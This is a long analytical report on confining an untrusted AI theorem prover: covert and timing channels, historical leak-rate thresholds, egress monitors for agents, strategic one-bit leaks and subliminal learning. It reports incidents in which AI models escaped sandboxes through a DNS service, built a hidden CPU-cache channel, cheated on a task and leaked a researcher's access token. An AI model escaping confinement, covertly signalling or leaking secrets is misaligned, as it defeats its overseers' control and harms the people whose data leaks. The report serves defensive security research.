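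In tests where each program had half of the cache, the average slowdown was 3.4% on the Intel processor and 1.1% on the Arm one, with a worst case of about 11%. Most operators of a prover would probably accept this slowdown.

A bigger limitation is the memory bus, which no mainstream processor at the time could divide strictly between programs. Ge and colleagues therefore claim to confine a program only if nothing from another security domain runs at the same time, even on another core. They consider covert channels impossible to prevent in a public cloud, where customers' machines run side by side and can communicate with the outside. There they aim only to stop side channels, in which a program leaks by accident through its normal work. A side channel is usually orders of magnitude slower than a covert channel through the same hardware, because the program isn't designed to send data. An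 untrusted prover might leak deliberately, and so reach the faster rate of a covert channel.

A prover with a computer to itself automatically meets the one-at-a-time condition. Time protection would be more useful for separating the prover from monitoring software on the same computer. The kernel could alternate between the two and clear the processor's state at each switch, so that the prover's use of the caches would not affect the monitor's reports to the outside.

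In 2019, Ge and colleagues thought proving the absence of timing channels in a realistic system was beyond the available methods. In September 2026, Sison reported in *Where are we with Time Protection* that a machine-checked proof for seL4 was still in progress. The team had first tried to track every memory address the kernel touches, but this broke existing proofs in at least 685 places. It is now trying to prove that the kernel never holds references to memory outside an approved set.

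Sison also reported that sending data one way through shared memory can leak information back to the sender, because the receiver's reads change the cache in a way the sender can detect. Copying the data between separate areas of memory closes this channel but adds about 19–34% overhead to each page transfer. The team is now working with a new processor design that can clear selected parts of its largest cache. Copying is fast enough for a prover, which takes in one statement and outputs one file, because copying even a few gigabytes takes very little time compared with finding the proof.

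### Signals from an isolated machine

A computer with no connections still gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves, and its power consumption changes with its work. This is why Yudkowsky's Bob worried about the currents in the AI's transistors. A computer takes minutes to warm up or cool down, so heat can probably carry no more than tens of bits an hour, while an indicator light or a radio signal can change thousands of times a second. Over 95 hours, a channel carrying 10 bits an hour would leak 950 bits, and one carrying 1,000 bits a second would leak about 43 megabytes. A release schedule does not affect these channels, but each needs a sensor within range. Operators can keep microphones, cameras and other electronics out of the room, cover the lights, shield the machine, and prevent outsiders from measuring its power supply.

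### Batches and conversations

Batch proving suits the strongest of these defences, a fixed release time. A few days' delay hardly matters for a problem that has been open for decades, and operators can get the one-bit limit without understanding the prover or its hardware. They can also give the prover its own computer, which removes the other programs that fuzzy time and time protection are meant to guard against.

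A prover that works with a mathematician in conversation cannot wait 96 hours before each reply. If it sends 100 replies a day, and each can arrive at any of 1,023 distinguishable moments or not at all, their timing could carry up to 1,000 bits a day. Releasing every reply exactly two minutes after the question would reduce this to at most 100 bits, but the mathematician would spend more than three hours a day waiting. Predictive mitigation could shorten the wait if most replies took a similar time, but mathematical questions vary so much in difficulty that its predictions would often fail. Displaying replies word by word would allow the timing of each word to carry information too.

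Fuzzy time does not help here, because the mathematician has a clock. Time protection can stop other programs from receiving timing signals, but the mathematician still sees when each reply arrives. If the prover can write freely, timing is not the largest channel, because a single 200-character reply can carry more information than the arrival times of a whole day's replies.

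## What rates have been accepted and achieved in practice

Operators who cannot close every channel have to decide how fast a leak they will tolerate. The US Department of Defense gave figures for this in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a scheme for rating computers that handle classified information. The department first published the criteria in 1983 and made a slightly revised version a departmental standard in December 1985. Developers had to search their system for storage channels to get a B2 rating, and for timing channels as well to get a B3. The highest rating, A1, also required formal methods.

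### The 1985 thresholds

A short chapter of the criteria, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, deals with how fast is too fast. Slowing a channel down often slows the computer for honest users as well, so developers have to trade one against the other. The chapter gives them three figures:

- A channel that carries more than 100 bits per second is "high", and a system that holds classified data should not contain one. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about this rate, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a common device could print.
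- A channel that carries less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings. Every such system has some slow channels deep in its design, and removing them could be very expensive.
- If a channel might carry more than 1 bit in 10 seconds, administrators should be able to audit its use wherever possible. Auditing need not slow the system, and it gives them a chance to notice a serious leak and stop it.

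The auditing threshold was lower than the acceptable rate. A channel of half a bit per second was acceptable in most settings, but administrators were still supposed to be able to see when somebody used it.

These reasons concern the cost of repairs and the speed of terminals, and have little to do with the value of the secrets. Gligor conceded in the 1993 guide that no specific policy justified the figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second.

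### Remove, slow down or audit

The 1993 guide divides the work into identifying channels, estimating their capacity and handling them. Kemmerer's matrix and flow analysis belong to the first stage, and Millen's method and the shortcut belong to the second. For the third, Gligor sets out the policy that the criteria imply:

1. Wherever possible, eliminate any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second.
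2. If that is not possible, slow the channel to 1 bit per second or less, again wherever possible.
3. Audit the remaining channels that are faster than 0.1 bits per second.
4. Ignore the rest.

Because of the words "wherever possible", a system could earn a high rating even if some of its channels ran faster than 1 bit per second.

Eliminating a covert channel usually means that programs stop sharing something, and the effect on performance varies enormously. Unix programs at different levels of secrecy can use separate sets of names for the objects through which they communicate, with no significant loss of speed. Separating their use of a memory bus is much harder. Gligor suggests running programs at the same time only if they have the same level of secrecy. If every waiting program has a different level, all but one of the processors stand idle. A proving service that treated each customer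 as a separate level could therefore serve only one customer at a time on each machine.

Some channels can be slowed with little disruption. Many systems number new programs sequentially, which creates a channel that typically carries 10 to 500 bits per second. If the system instead picks the numbers at random from a large enough range, the rate becomes negligible and users notice no difference. Delaying error messages also causes little disruption, and Gligor recommends making the delays adjustable because the same channel runs faster on a faster computer.

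Developers can also run dummy programs that disturb the channel at random, but these slow down everything else. At best they reduce a typical channel's rate by about 75%. That would cut the Secure Xenix file-table channel from 47.63 bits per second to about 12, which is still well above the acceptable rate.

Auditing does not slow a channel and works only as a deterrent. The criteria required systems to support auditing but did not require anyone to use it. An auditor usually cannot tell what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the data first. The auditor also cannot distinguish a real message from noise unless the record shows only 0s or only 1s. The same system call might be used to send, to receive, or for something unrelated to the channel. Deterrence suits an employee who fears losing a security clearance better than a prover, although operators could use the audit to decide when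 to stop a run.

### Results for evaluated systems

Gligor's guide works through two Secure Xenix channels. The first uses the file table and had a rate of 47.63 bits per second, which was below "high" but far above acceptable. The second depends on whether a directory is empty, which a program can discover by trying to delete it. The guide puts this channel's capacity at 0.512 bits per second, but its shortcut gives 0.572. These figures can't both be right, because a channel's rate can't exceed its capacity. Applying Millen's method to the guide's own timings gives about 0.74. All three figures are below 1 bit per second, so the channel was acceptable but needed auditing.

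A successful deletion apparently took 0.18 seconds and a failed one took 3.02. A deliberate delay on the error message would explain the difference. If failures had been as quick as successes, the shortcut would have given about 3 bits per second, so a delay of this length would have been enough to bring the channel under the limit.

Fast hardware channels were harder to slow. In the company's own tests, fuzzy time cut the VAX bus channel from over 1,000 bits per second to under 10, which was no longer "high" but could still be ten times the rate the 1985 test accepted. Time protection for seL4 did much better on most channels, but it left a leak of perhaps 25 bits per second in the second-level cache, which would also have failed that test.

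Gligor estimates that processor-scheduling channels could carry 5 to 300 bits per second on workstations of the early 1990s, but considers them much harder to use than the directory channel, because the sender has little control over the scheduler and other programs add noise. However, a noisy channel is also harder to audit correctly, so a sender trying to avoid discovery might prefer one.

### What a slow channel carries in a year

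A covert channel can run day and night, so even a low rate adds up. The table shows how much data each rate would leak in a year and how long it would take to leak an encryption key, a page of text and an AI model. The key has 256 bits, a common size today. The page has 3,000 one-byte characters. The model has a trillion one-byte parameters, which take up a terabyte.

| Rate | Total in a year | Key | Page of text | Model weights |
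|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per day | 730 bits | 4 months | 33 years | 11 billion years |
| 0.1 bits per second | 394 kilobytes | 43 minutes | 3 days | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 3.9 megabytes | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 394 megabytes | 3 seconds | 4 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 360,000 bits per second | 1.4 terabytes | Under 1 millisecond | Under 0.1 seconds | 8 months |

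The first row is the limit davidad suggested for an AI's answers, the next three are the thresholds of 1985, and the last is the rate measured between two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. A channel slow enough to ignore under the 1985 thresholds could still leak 33 keys a day. A channel at the acceptable rate of 1 bit per second could leak 43 kilobytes, or about 14 pages, during a 95-hour proof search.

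Gligor recognized this problem and argued that the limit should depend on what a system protects. The guide gives the example of a computer that processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops and has a channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate considered "high". The channel leaks one image in about 200 seconds, or 18 in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor considers this threat negligible, mainly because an audit would probably detect anyone who ran the channel for longer. That is a large assumption, since the whole collection would leak in about 24 days.

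The opposite example is a computer that generates 64-bit keys, each used for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would reveal a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. At that rate, a key expires before the channel has finished sending it.

The same reasoning gives a limit for a prover. Suppose a mathematician wants to keep a conjecture secret for a year before publishing it, and its statement takes 1,200 bits. The prover must then leak no more than about 3 bits a day. The limit for session keys, 173 bits a day, would let the whole statement leak within a week. Davidad's proposed limit of 2 bits a day is about right for this purpose, and is 1/43,200 of the rate considered acceptable in 1985.

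### Why traffic limits protect weights better than small secrets

Some AI laboratories limit how much data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. This defence works because the weights are large. If the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte would take at least 100 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The same limit would not stop the theft of small secrets such as cryptographic keys, because 10 gigabytes can hold over 300 million of them.

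A traffic limit also works without anyone having to understand the traffic. It counts every byte that leaves, including data that a thief has encrypted or hidden in ordinary files. The one-bit limit on a verdict has the same advantage. However, a traffic limit covers only the network connection, and data could still leave through other channels, such as shared hardware.

Stealing the weights at 100 bits per second would still take about 250 years if they were compressed to a tenth of their size. A tenfold error in the estimated rate matters much more for a key. If operators believe that a channel carries 2 bits a day and it actually carries 20, a key leaks in 13 days instead of four months.

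A traffic limit protects less when a prover's operators release whole proofs, because it has to be high enough to let the proofs through. The compressed file of the Riemann proof takes up 7.7 gigabytes. A terabyte of weights would fill 130 files of that size, so a limit might still protect the weights reasonably well. But one such file can hold more than two million pages of text, so the limit does almost nothing to stop an unpublished conjecture from leaking. Operators who release only verdicts can set the limit at one bit per question.

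### The current US standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now publishes the main American catalogue of security controls, which includes an entry on covert channels, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*. Organizations that adopt the control must analyse which aspects of a system's communications could serve as covert storage or timing channels, and estimate the maximum bandwidth of those channels. Three optional additions cover testing some of the channels to see which work, reducing their bandwidth, and measuring it during normal use.

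The entry gives no figures like those of 1985. An organization that chooses to reduce its channels sets its own maximum. None of the catalogue's baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems of a given sensitivity, includes the control. A system can therefore meet the baseline for high-impact systems even if no one has looked for covert channels in it.

This makes some sense, since most office computers have easier ways to leak information. According to the guidance that accompanies the control, the analysis is worthwhile where information might cross between security domains without permission, as in a system that holds export-controlled data and has outside connections. A prover that works on confidential problems and reports to outsiders fits that description, so its operators would have to add the control themselves and choose their own number.

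### Counting the bits that leave an AI agent

Some designers of software for AI agents have recently returned to the idea of a limited rate. The most explicit proposal is by Metere, whose permission filter was described earlier. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a program that inspects everything an agent sends. The paper assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send, but not the program.

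The monitor keeps a separate account for each destination. The account works like this:

1. The operators choose a rate, and the account fills with credit at that rate, one unit for each bit of possible hidden data.
2. A scanner estimates how much hidden data an outgoing message could contain. For a block of n random-looking characters, for example, the estimate can be as high as 6n bits.
3. The monitor subtracts the estimate from the account.
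4. Once the account is empty, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages to that destination.

Suppose an account gains 100 bits a day and can hold at most 1,000. Once the account is full, an agent can send messages with an estimated 1,000 hidden bits at once, but no more than 37,500 in a year. The cap limits how much can leak suddenly, and the daily rate limits how much can leak over time, in the spirit of Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion.

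The monitor also rewrites a message before it leaves, to remove places where data could hide. Changes that lose nothing, such as standardizing the spacing, take effect from the start. Riskier ones, such as having a language model rephrase the text, can first run in a trial mode. If the rephrasing model is unavailable, the text goes out without that step. To limit leaks through timing, the monitor can add random delays or send messages on a fixed schedule. Metere accepts that only the fixed schedule closes the timing channel completely.

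Metere tested the monitor with fifteen programs that hide data in text, images and sound, and measured the mutual information between the hidden bits and the bits a receiver recovered. It was zero for every channel except the average brightness of images, a channel the monitor could limit but not remove without ruining the image. An agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent, so Metere does not claim that the monitor prevents all leaks.

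The tests have the same weakness that Gray found in the tests of fuzzy time. They show that fifteen known methods fail, but a better method might succeed, so a measured zero is not an upper bound on capacity. The account has a related problem, because it can count only the hidden data that the scanner flags. If a prover encoded a message in its choice between two sensible lemmas, the scanner would probably classify the proof as ordinary mathematics and count little or no hidden data. A checker that returns only verdicts avoids this problem because nobody has to estimate what the proof might contain.

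Other designs restrict agents without keeping such an account. In *AgenticOS*, an operating system architecture proposed mainly by engineers at Tencent, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list covert channels among the threats they consider. They name four possible carriers: how often an agent makes requests, the size of its outputs, differences in timing, and whether a particular interface exists. A gateway pads outputs to standard sizes and controls how fast they leave, and the system's core gives each agent processor time on a predetermined schedule. These remedies would have been familiar in the 1990s. Zhao and colleagues present the padding and pacing as ways to reduce the channels' bandwidth, not to close them.

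L3M (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) is software from Amazon for running AI agents. It is written in Lean, so its developers can prove theorems about the code that actually runs. An agent needs a token for every kind of access, including any use of the network, and it cannot give itself more tokens. No process that can read private data may send data out. If one step of a plan has access to private source code, neither that step nor any later step can use the network.

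This rule limits which processes can send data, unlike Metere's account, which limits how much data can be sent. The rule would suit a prover, because the process that knows the confidential problem would have no connection to the outside. Covert-channel analysis would still be needed, since that process might signal to another one through shared hardware. The theorem that Eisenach and colleagues label "confinement" is also much narrower than Lampson's idea. It shows that an agent's file tools cannot name a path outside its assigned folders, and the software has to check separately for links that lead elsewhere.

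### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was taking a test that involved searching for information, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model found it could reach a service that looks up website addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. This failure of confinement had little to do with slow channels. After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models, its second pause in under three months. The first followed an incident in July, when thousands of its agents got out of their sandbox and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

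According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Even a channel of 1 bit per second could leak 35 encryption keys of 256 bits each in that time.

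The model used a covert channel in the broad sense of the term, because an address-lookup service is not meant for conversations with a chatbot. But it did not have to signal through a disk or a cache, since it could reach a network service that its sandbox should have blocked. In its report, as quoted by Kahn, OpenAI blames "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". In Lampson's terms, total isolation had failed, and limiting the capacity of hidden channels would not have been the right fix.

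Covert channels in the narrower sense appeared during the tests that followed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes a move to offline environments and a large exercise in which the company's strongest models attacked their own containment. The exercise showed that models could communicate across isolated tasks. 虎嗅网's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), a Chinese news article whose title means "agents can't be locked up", reports that two agents in separate virtual machines on one computer, without a network connection or a shared file, exchanged messages through channels including the processor's cache and a shared storage device. The channels were slow. OpenAI had asked the agents to look for gaps in the isolation and had given them source code, configuration details and information about vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team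 AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* also reported the result.

These carriers were already known, but AI agents can now find and use them, at least with this kind of help, so operators can no longer assume that a prover lacks the skill. Both agents were on the same computer, however, and a prover with a machine to itself has no neighbour to signal to in this way.

TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's internal models, while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, published a researcher's GitHub access token in a public repository. It did not need a covert channel to do this. Such a token is only a few dozen characters long, so a limit on outgoing traffic designed to protect model weights would not have stopped the leak. The leak would have been impossible if the machine had had no network connection or had never held the token.

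## Whether a limit on bits is a limit on harm

A leaked access token of a few dozen characters can do a lot of damage, and some secrets are much smaller. One bit is enough to reveal whether a company's design has a flaw. In June 2026 Schroeder de Witt argued that capable AI systems could pick out such secrets to leak, so limiting the size of a leak does not necessarily limit the harm.

### The strategic confinement argument

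Schroeder de Witt starts from Lampson's example of the bill and takes away Lampson's remedy. The bill now comes from a complicated proprietary program, so the customer can no longer calculate it and can only check that the amount looks plausible. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The customer still has one guarantee. The owner can learn at most the capacity of the bill, multiplied by the number of bills.
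2. This guarantee limits how much the owner learns, but not what it is about. An ordinary program has no reason to leak a customer's credit score in preference to any other fragment of the record.
3. Suppose instead that the service and its owner are both strategic, meaning that each can reason about what the other will do. They also know similar things about the world, so some choices stand out to both of them. Game theorists call these focal points, or Schelling points.
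4. If one fact is much more damaging than the rest, and both parties know it, the service does not have to say which fact it is reporting. It only has to send the value.
5. The value may be a single bit. A channel that the customer considers negligible can then do most of the harm of a full leak.

One objection is that this is only data compression with a codebook both parties already own, and Lampson's framework always allowed for codes. Schroeder de Witt accepts that description but says the danger is that a strategic sender chooses what to keep by its consequences. The capacity limits still hold for every sender, but they don't ensure that a message with little information does little harm.

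That step is sound again if the operators can establish any one of three things:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver do not share enough to make a harmful fact stand out to both.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose.

Ordinary capacity limits often meet the last condition when the harm is spread over many bits, as with a conjecture that takes 1,200 bits to state. A yes-or-no fact is much harder to protect, and even a channel that meets the condition can do harm. For example, the prover with a 50% chance of proving each problem has a capacity of 0.32 bits per problem. It could submit any proof it finds if a design has a flaw, and nothing if the design is sound. A receiver who knows this, and who initially thought a flaw as likely as not, will guess correctly 75% of the time instead of 50%. The condition holds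 because the fact has 1 bit of entropy, but the receiver has still learned a good deal. Schroeder de Witt says elsewhere in the note that bounding the harm would require a channel that carries almost no information about the fact.

### What one bit is worth to an adversary

People who measure leaks already knew that leaks of the same number of bits can do different amounts of harm. They describe an adversary's aims with a gain function, which gives the adversary's gain from each possible guess for each possible value of the secret (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016, *Compositional security and collateral leakage*). Under the "miracle theorem", which Mestel (2019) recounts in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, a channel with N possible outputs can multiply an adversary's expected gain by at most N, for any gain function with no negative values.

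One verdict can therefore at most double what an adversary expects to gain, even if the prover is strategic. This limits harm only relative to what the adversary could expect without the verdict. Suppose a rival company gains $10 million by identifying a secret. If the secret is a 256-bit key, the rival's expected gain is practically zero, even after doubling. If the secret is whether a design has a flaw, and the odds are even, the verdict can raise the expected gain from $5 million to $10 million.

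The requirement that no gain is negative also matters. If a right guess would earn the rival $10 million and a wrong one would cost it $10 million, guessing blindly is worth nothing on average, while guessing with a single reliable bit is worth $10 million. Because the value starts at zero, the increase can't be expressed as a multiple.

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this earlier work but notes that in its models the analyst chooses the gain function, whereas strategic agents choose for themselves which fact to leak. Operators could still use the theorem if they listed the most damaging facts and assumed the agent would leak the worst one.

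The list would have to include facts that the prover never handles. Bordenabe and colleagues describe a user who must replace a one-letter password, chosen from A, B and C, with a different one. An onlooker learns one letter that is not the new password. If the old password still protects another account, the onlooker's chance of guessing it rises from one in three to one in two, although the program that changed the password is not connected to that account. Mestel shows that a channel's capacity also limits leaks of this kind, so operators can bound them without knowing which outside facts are related to the secret.

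### What a prover knows and who is listening

Even a prover given only public mathematics, and so with no customer secrets to leak, could send a harmful signal. Another copy of the same model, running somewhere with internet access, might take a verdict agreed in advance as a cue to act, and that cue needs only one bit.

A prover working on a private problem may know something more damaging than the text of the conjecture, and often the most sensitive bit is the verdict. If a company asks for a proof that its braking software always responds in time, its competitors would like to know that no proof was accepted. The company can deal with this by keeping the verdict to itself. Schroeder de Witt's argument adds the case of a public verdict on one question that secretly answers another. Operators can largely prevent this by never giving private material to a prover whose verdicts they intend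 to publish.

The receiver also needs to understand the signal. A mathematician who reads "no accepted proof" beside a hard conjecture will normally conclude that the conjecture is hard. To learn a secret from it, they would have to suspect that the prover was withholding answers, and know which fact it was reporting and which verdict meant "yes". If the receiver did not already know which of about a thousand equally plausible facts was meant, the prover would need 10 bits, or ten verdicts, to identify it before sending its value.

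### How much models share

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players win by making the same choice without communicating. Two players who each pick a number from 1 to 100 at random match 1% of the time, but people do much better because they favor numbers like 1, 50 and 100. Aharon and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and asked each question 90 times, varying the order of the options.

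The models agreed with one another more often than people did when told simply to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families. More reasoning did not help, and one model sometimes reasoned at length and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled.

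These results make a shared focal point plausible, especially between copies of one model. They do not show that two models could settle on the same damaging fact about a company, or agree on what a missing proof means. Either would be harder than choosing from a short list that both players can see.

The models in these tests were general-purpose, as are the models behind h1 and the Claude formalizations. Restricting such a model to writing Lean limits its output but not its knowledge of companies, people or other AI systems, so it may still recognize which fact would do the most damage.

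A prover trained only on mathematics would presumably still share some focal points with other systems, such as 0, 1 or the first item in a list. But it would know little about why anyone cared about a particular theorem, which makes the condition on shared knowledge much easier to meet. This is an inference, since Aharon and colleagues did not test such a model. Operators would also have to check the names in the formal statement, because a definition called "brake_controller" reveals what a theorem is about. They could replace such names with arbitrary labels before giving the prover the file.

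### Receivers that need no agreement

A persuasive passage can influence a reader without any agreed code. Training data can also influence a model without one, sometimes even when the data seem unrelated to the result.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in a paper that *Nature* published the following year. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

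1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They take a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, and train it further on the numbers.
4. They ask the student many differently worded questions about its favorite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, although the word never appears in this training. The strength of the effect varies greatly with the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student named the cat 3% of the time when training could adjust all its weights, and 87% of the time when it learned through the smallest possible adapter, a few extra weights added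 to a frozen model.

Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was a by-product of such adapters. Feng and colleagues dispute this, because they also produced the effect without adapters by using far more data. Nief and colleagues' other main finding was that the effect depends heavily on context, so a test with the wrong instructions could miss it. One of their students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training, but in 0.9% when the instructions gave it a different name.

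Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, which also makes it love cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference. In a model with a different internal structure, the same numbers would not correspond to the same direction. The teacher and student therefore need no prior agreement, but having the same internal structure helps greatly.

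In Cloud and colleagues' experiments the preference passed only between models with a common base, meaning the same trained model as their starting point. It did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found weaker transfer without a common base. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers:

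| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The increase is in the probability that the student names the animal. The models were small, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that the student's general language ability had begun to decline.

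Later experiments went beyond favorite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another test, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of its own games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The chess student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word or symbol, which contain more information than the finished text.

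*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave only in response to a particular cue, passed weakly or not at all to a student model through a teacher's text, but could pass substantially through the teacher's output probabilities. This difference matters for proofs because a proof library normally stores only text.

### Training on machine-written proofs

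Developers already produce formal proofs in bulk as training data. *AIProver* (2026) describes a pipeline that used Claude Opus 5 to generate 18,747 examples from Mathlib for about $1,100. The pipeline compiles each example and, where a reference statement exists, checks that the example matches its meaning. About 88% of the examples compiled. Neither check screens for traits of the model that wrote the examples, and it is hard to see how a proof checker could.

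The closest evidence on mathematical data comes from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained teacher models to give harmful answers on medicine or sport, then had them solve ordinary mathematics problems. Student models trained on the solutions gave harmful answers to 25.6% of the test questions, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers. Training on the teachers' answers to general requests raised the rate to 57.6%, with fewer than a sixth as many examples per round. Mathematical solutions seem to transmit harmful behaviour less effectively than general answers do, but still enough to matter.

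The riskiest arrangement is to retrain the clean base model on proofs from an old prover that picked up a bad habit. Operators who discover the habit might do this to save time. It reproduces the conditions of the experiments almost exactly, because both provers share a base and the new one is trained on a large file of innocent-looking text. Using proofs from an unrelated model would be safer, as would testing the new prover on topics other than mathematics and under varied instructions.

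Putting the proofs into a standard form might help, but operators should not count on it. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's numbers with random lists that kept only how often each number appeared. These lists retained 40–92% of the transfer in one family of small models and 5–36% in another. Sorting the lemmas in a proof also leaves their frequencies unchanged.

Releasing only verdicts is a much stronger defense. Each completion in Feng and colleagues' experiment contained up to ten numbers of at most three digits, or about 100 bits, so the whole training set could hold at most about 320 kilobytes. The verdicts on all 672 PutnamBench problems hold 84 bytes. For this kind of receiver, a tight enough limit on bits probably limits the harm.

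None of these experiments trained a student on kernel-checked Lean proofs. Each student also learned from a single teacher, whereas a library like Mathlib mixes the work of many authors, which would probably dilute any one model's influence. The experiments passed on general tendencies and skills, not chosen messages. Dubiński and colleagues tried to transmit something arbitrary, the behavior of a small random neural network. The student partly learned it from the teacher's probabilities, but from the teacher's text it learned only the format of the answers. An unpublished conjecture would presumably be at least as hard to pass on this way, unless the prover encoded it deliberately.

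### When a true theorem is dangerous

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They also moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

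A result like this involves no covert channel. The danger is in the answer that people asked for, and a prover could produce it without hiding anything in it. Factorization shows that the usual measures miss this danger. A prover that returns the prime factors of a given number leaks at most 1 bit, because the answer is unique. But if the number is somebody's public key in RSA, a widely used encryption system, its factors reveal the private key.

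By Shannon's measure, the factors of a number give no information to someone who knows the number, because the number determines them. That person lacks only the computing time to find them. The same is true of theorems, since the axioms determine what is provable before anyone finds a proof. Measures of leakage count what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn, but a prover is useful because people's computing power is limited.

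A bare verdict offers some protection. If attackers learned only that a proof that a fast attack on a cipher exists had been accepted, they would know the attack was worth looking for but not how to carry it out. A full proof might contain the attack. Operators could screen questions for links to cryptography, keep sensitive proofs sealed and decide who receives each verdict, much as the two companies restricted their findings. Screening will miss some cases, because a question in pure number theory may turn out to matter for a cipher that nobody had in mind. Secrecy may not last long either, since Anthropic and OpenAI made their findings separately and note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.
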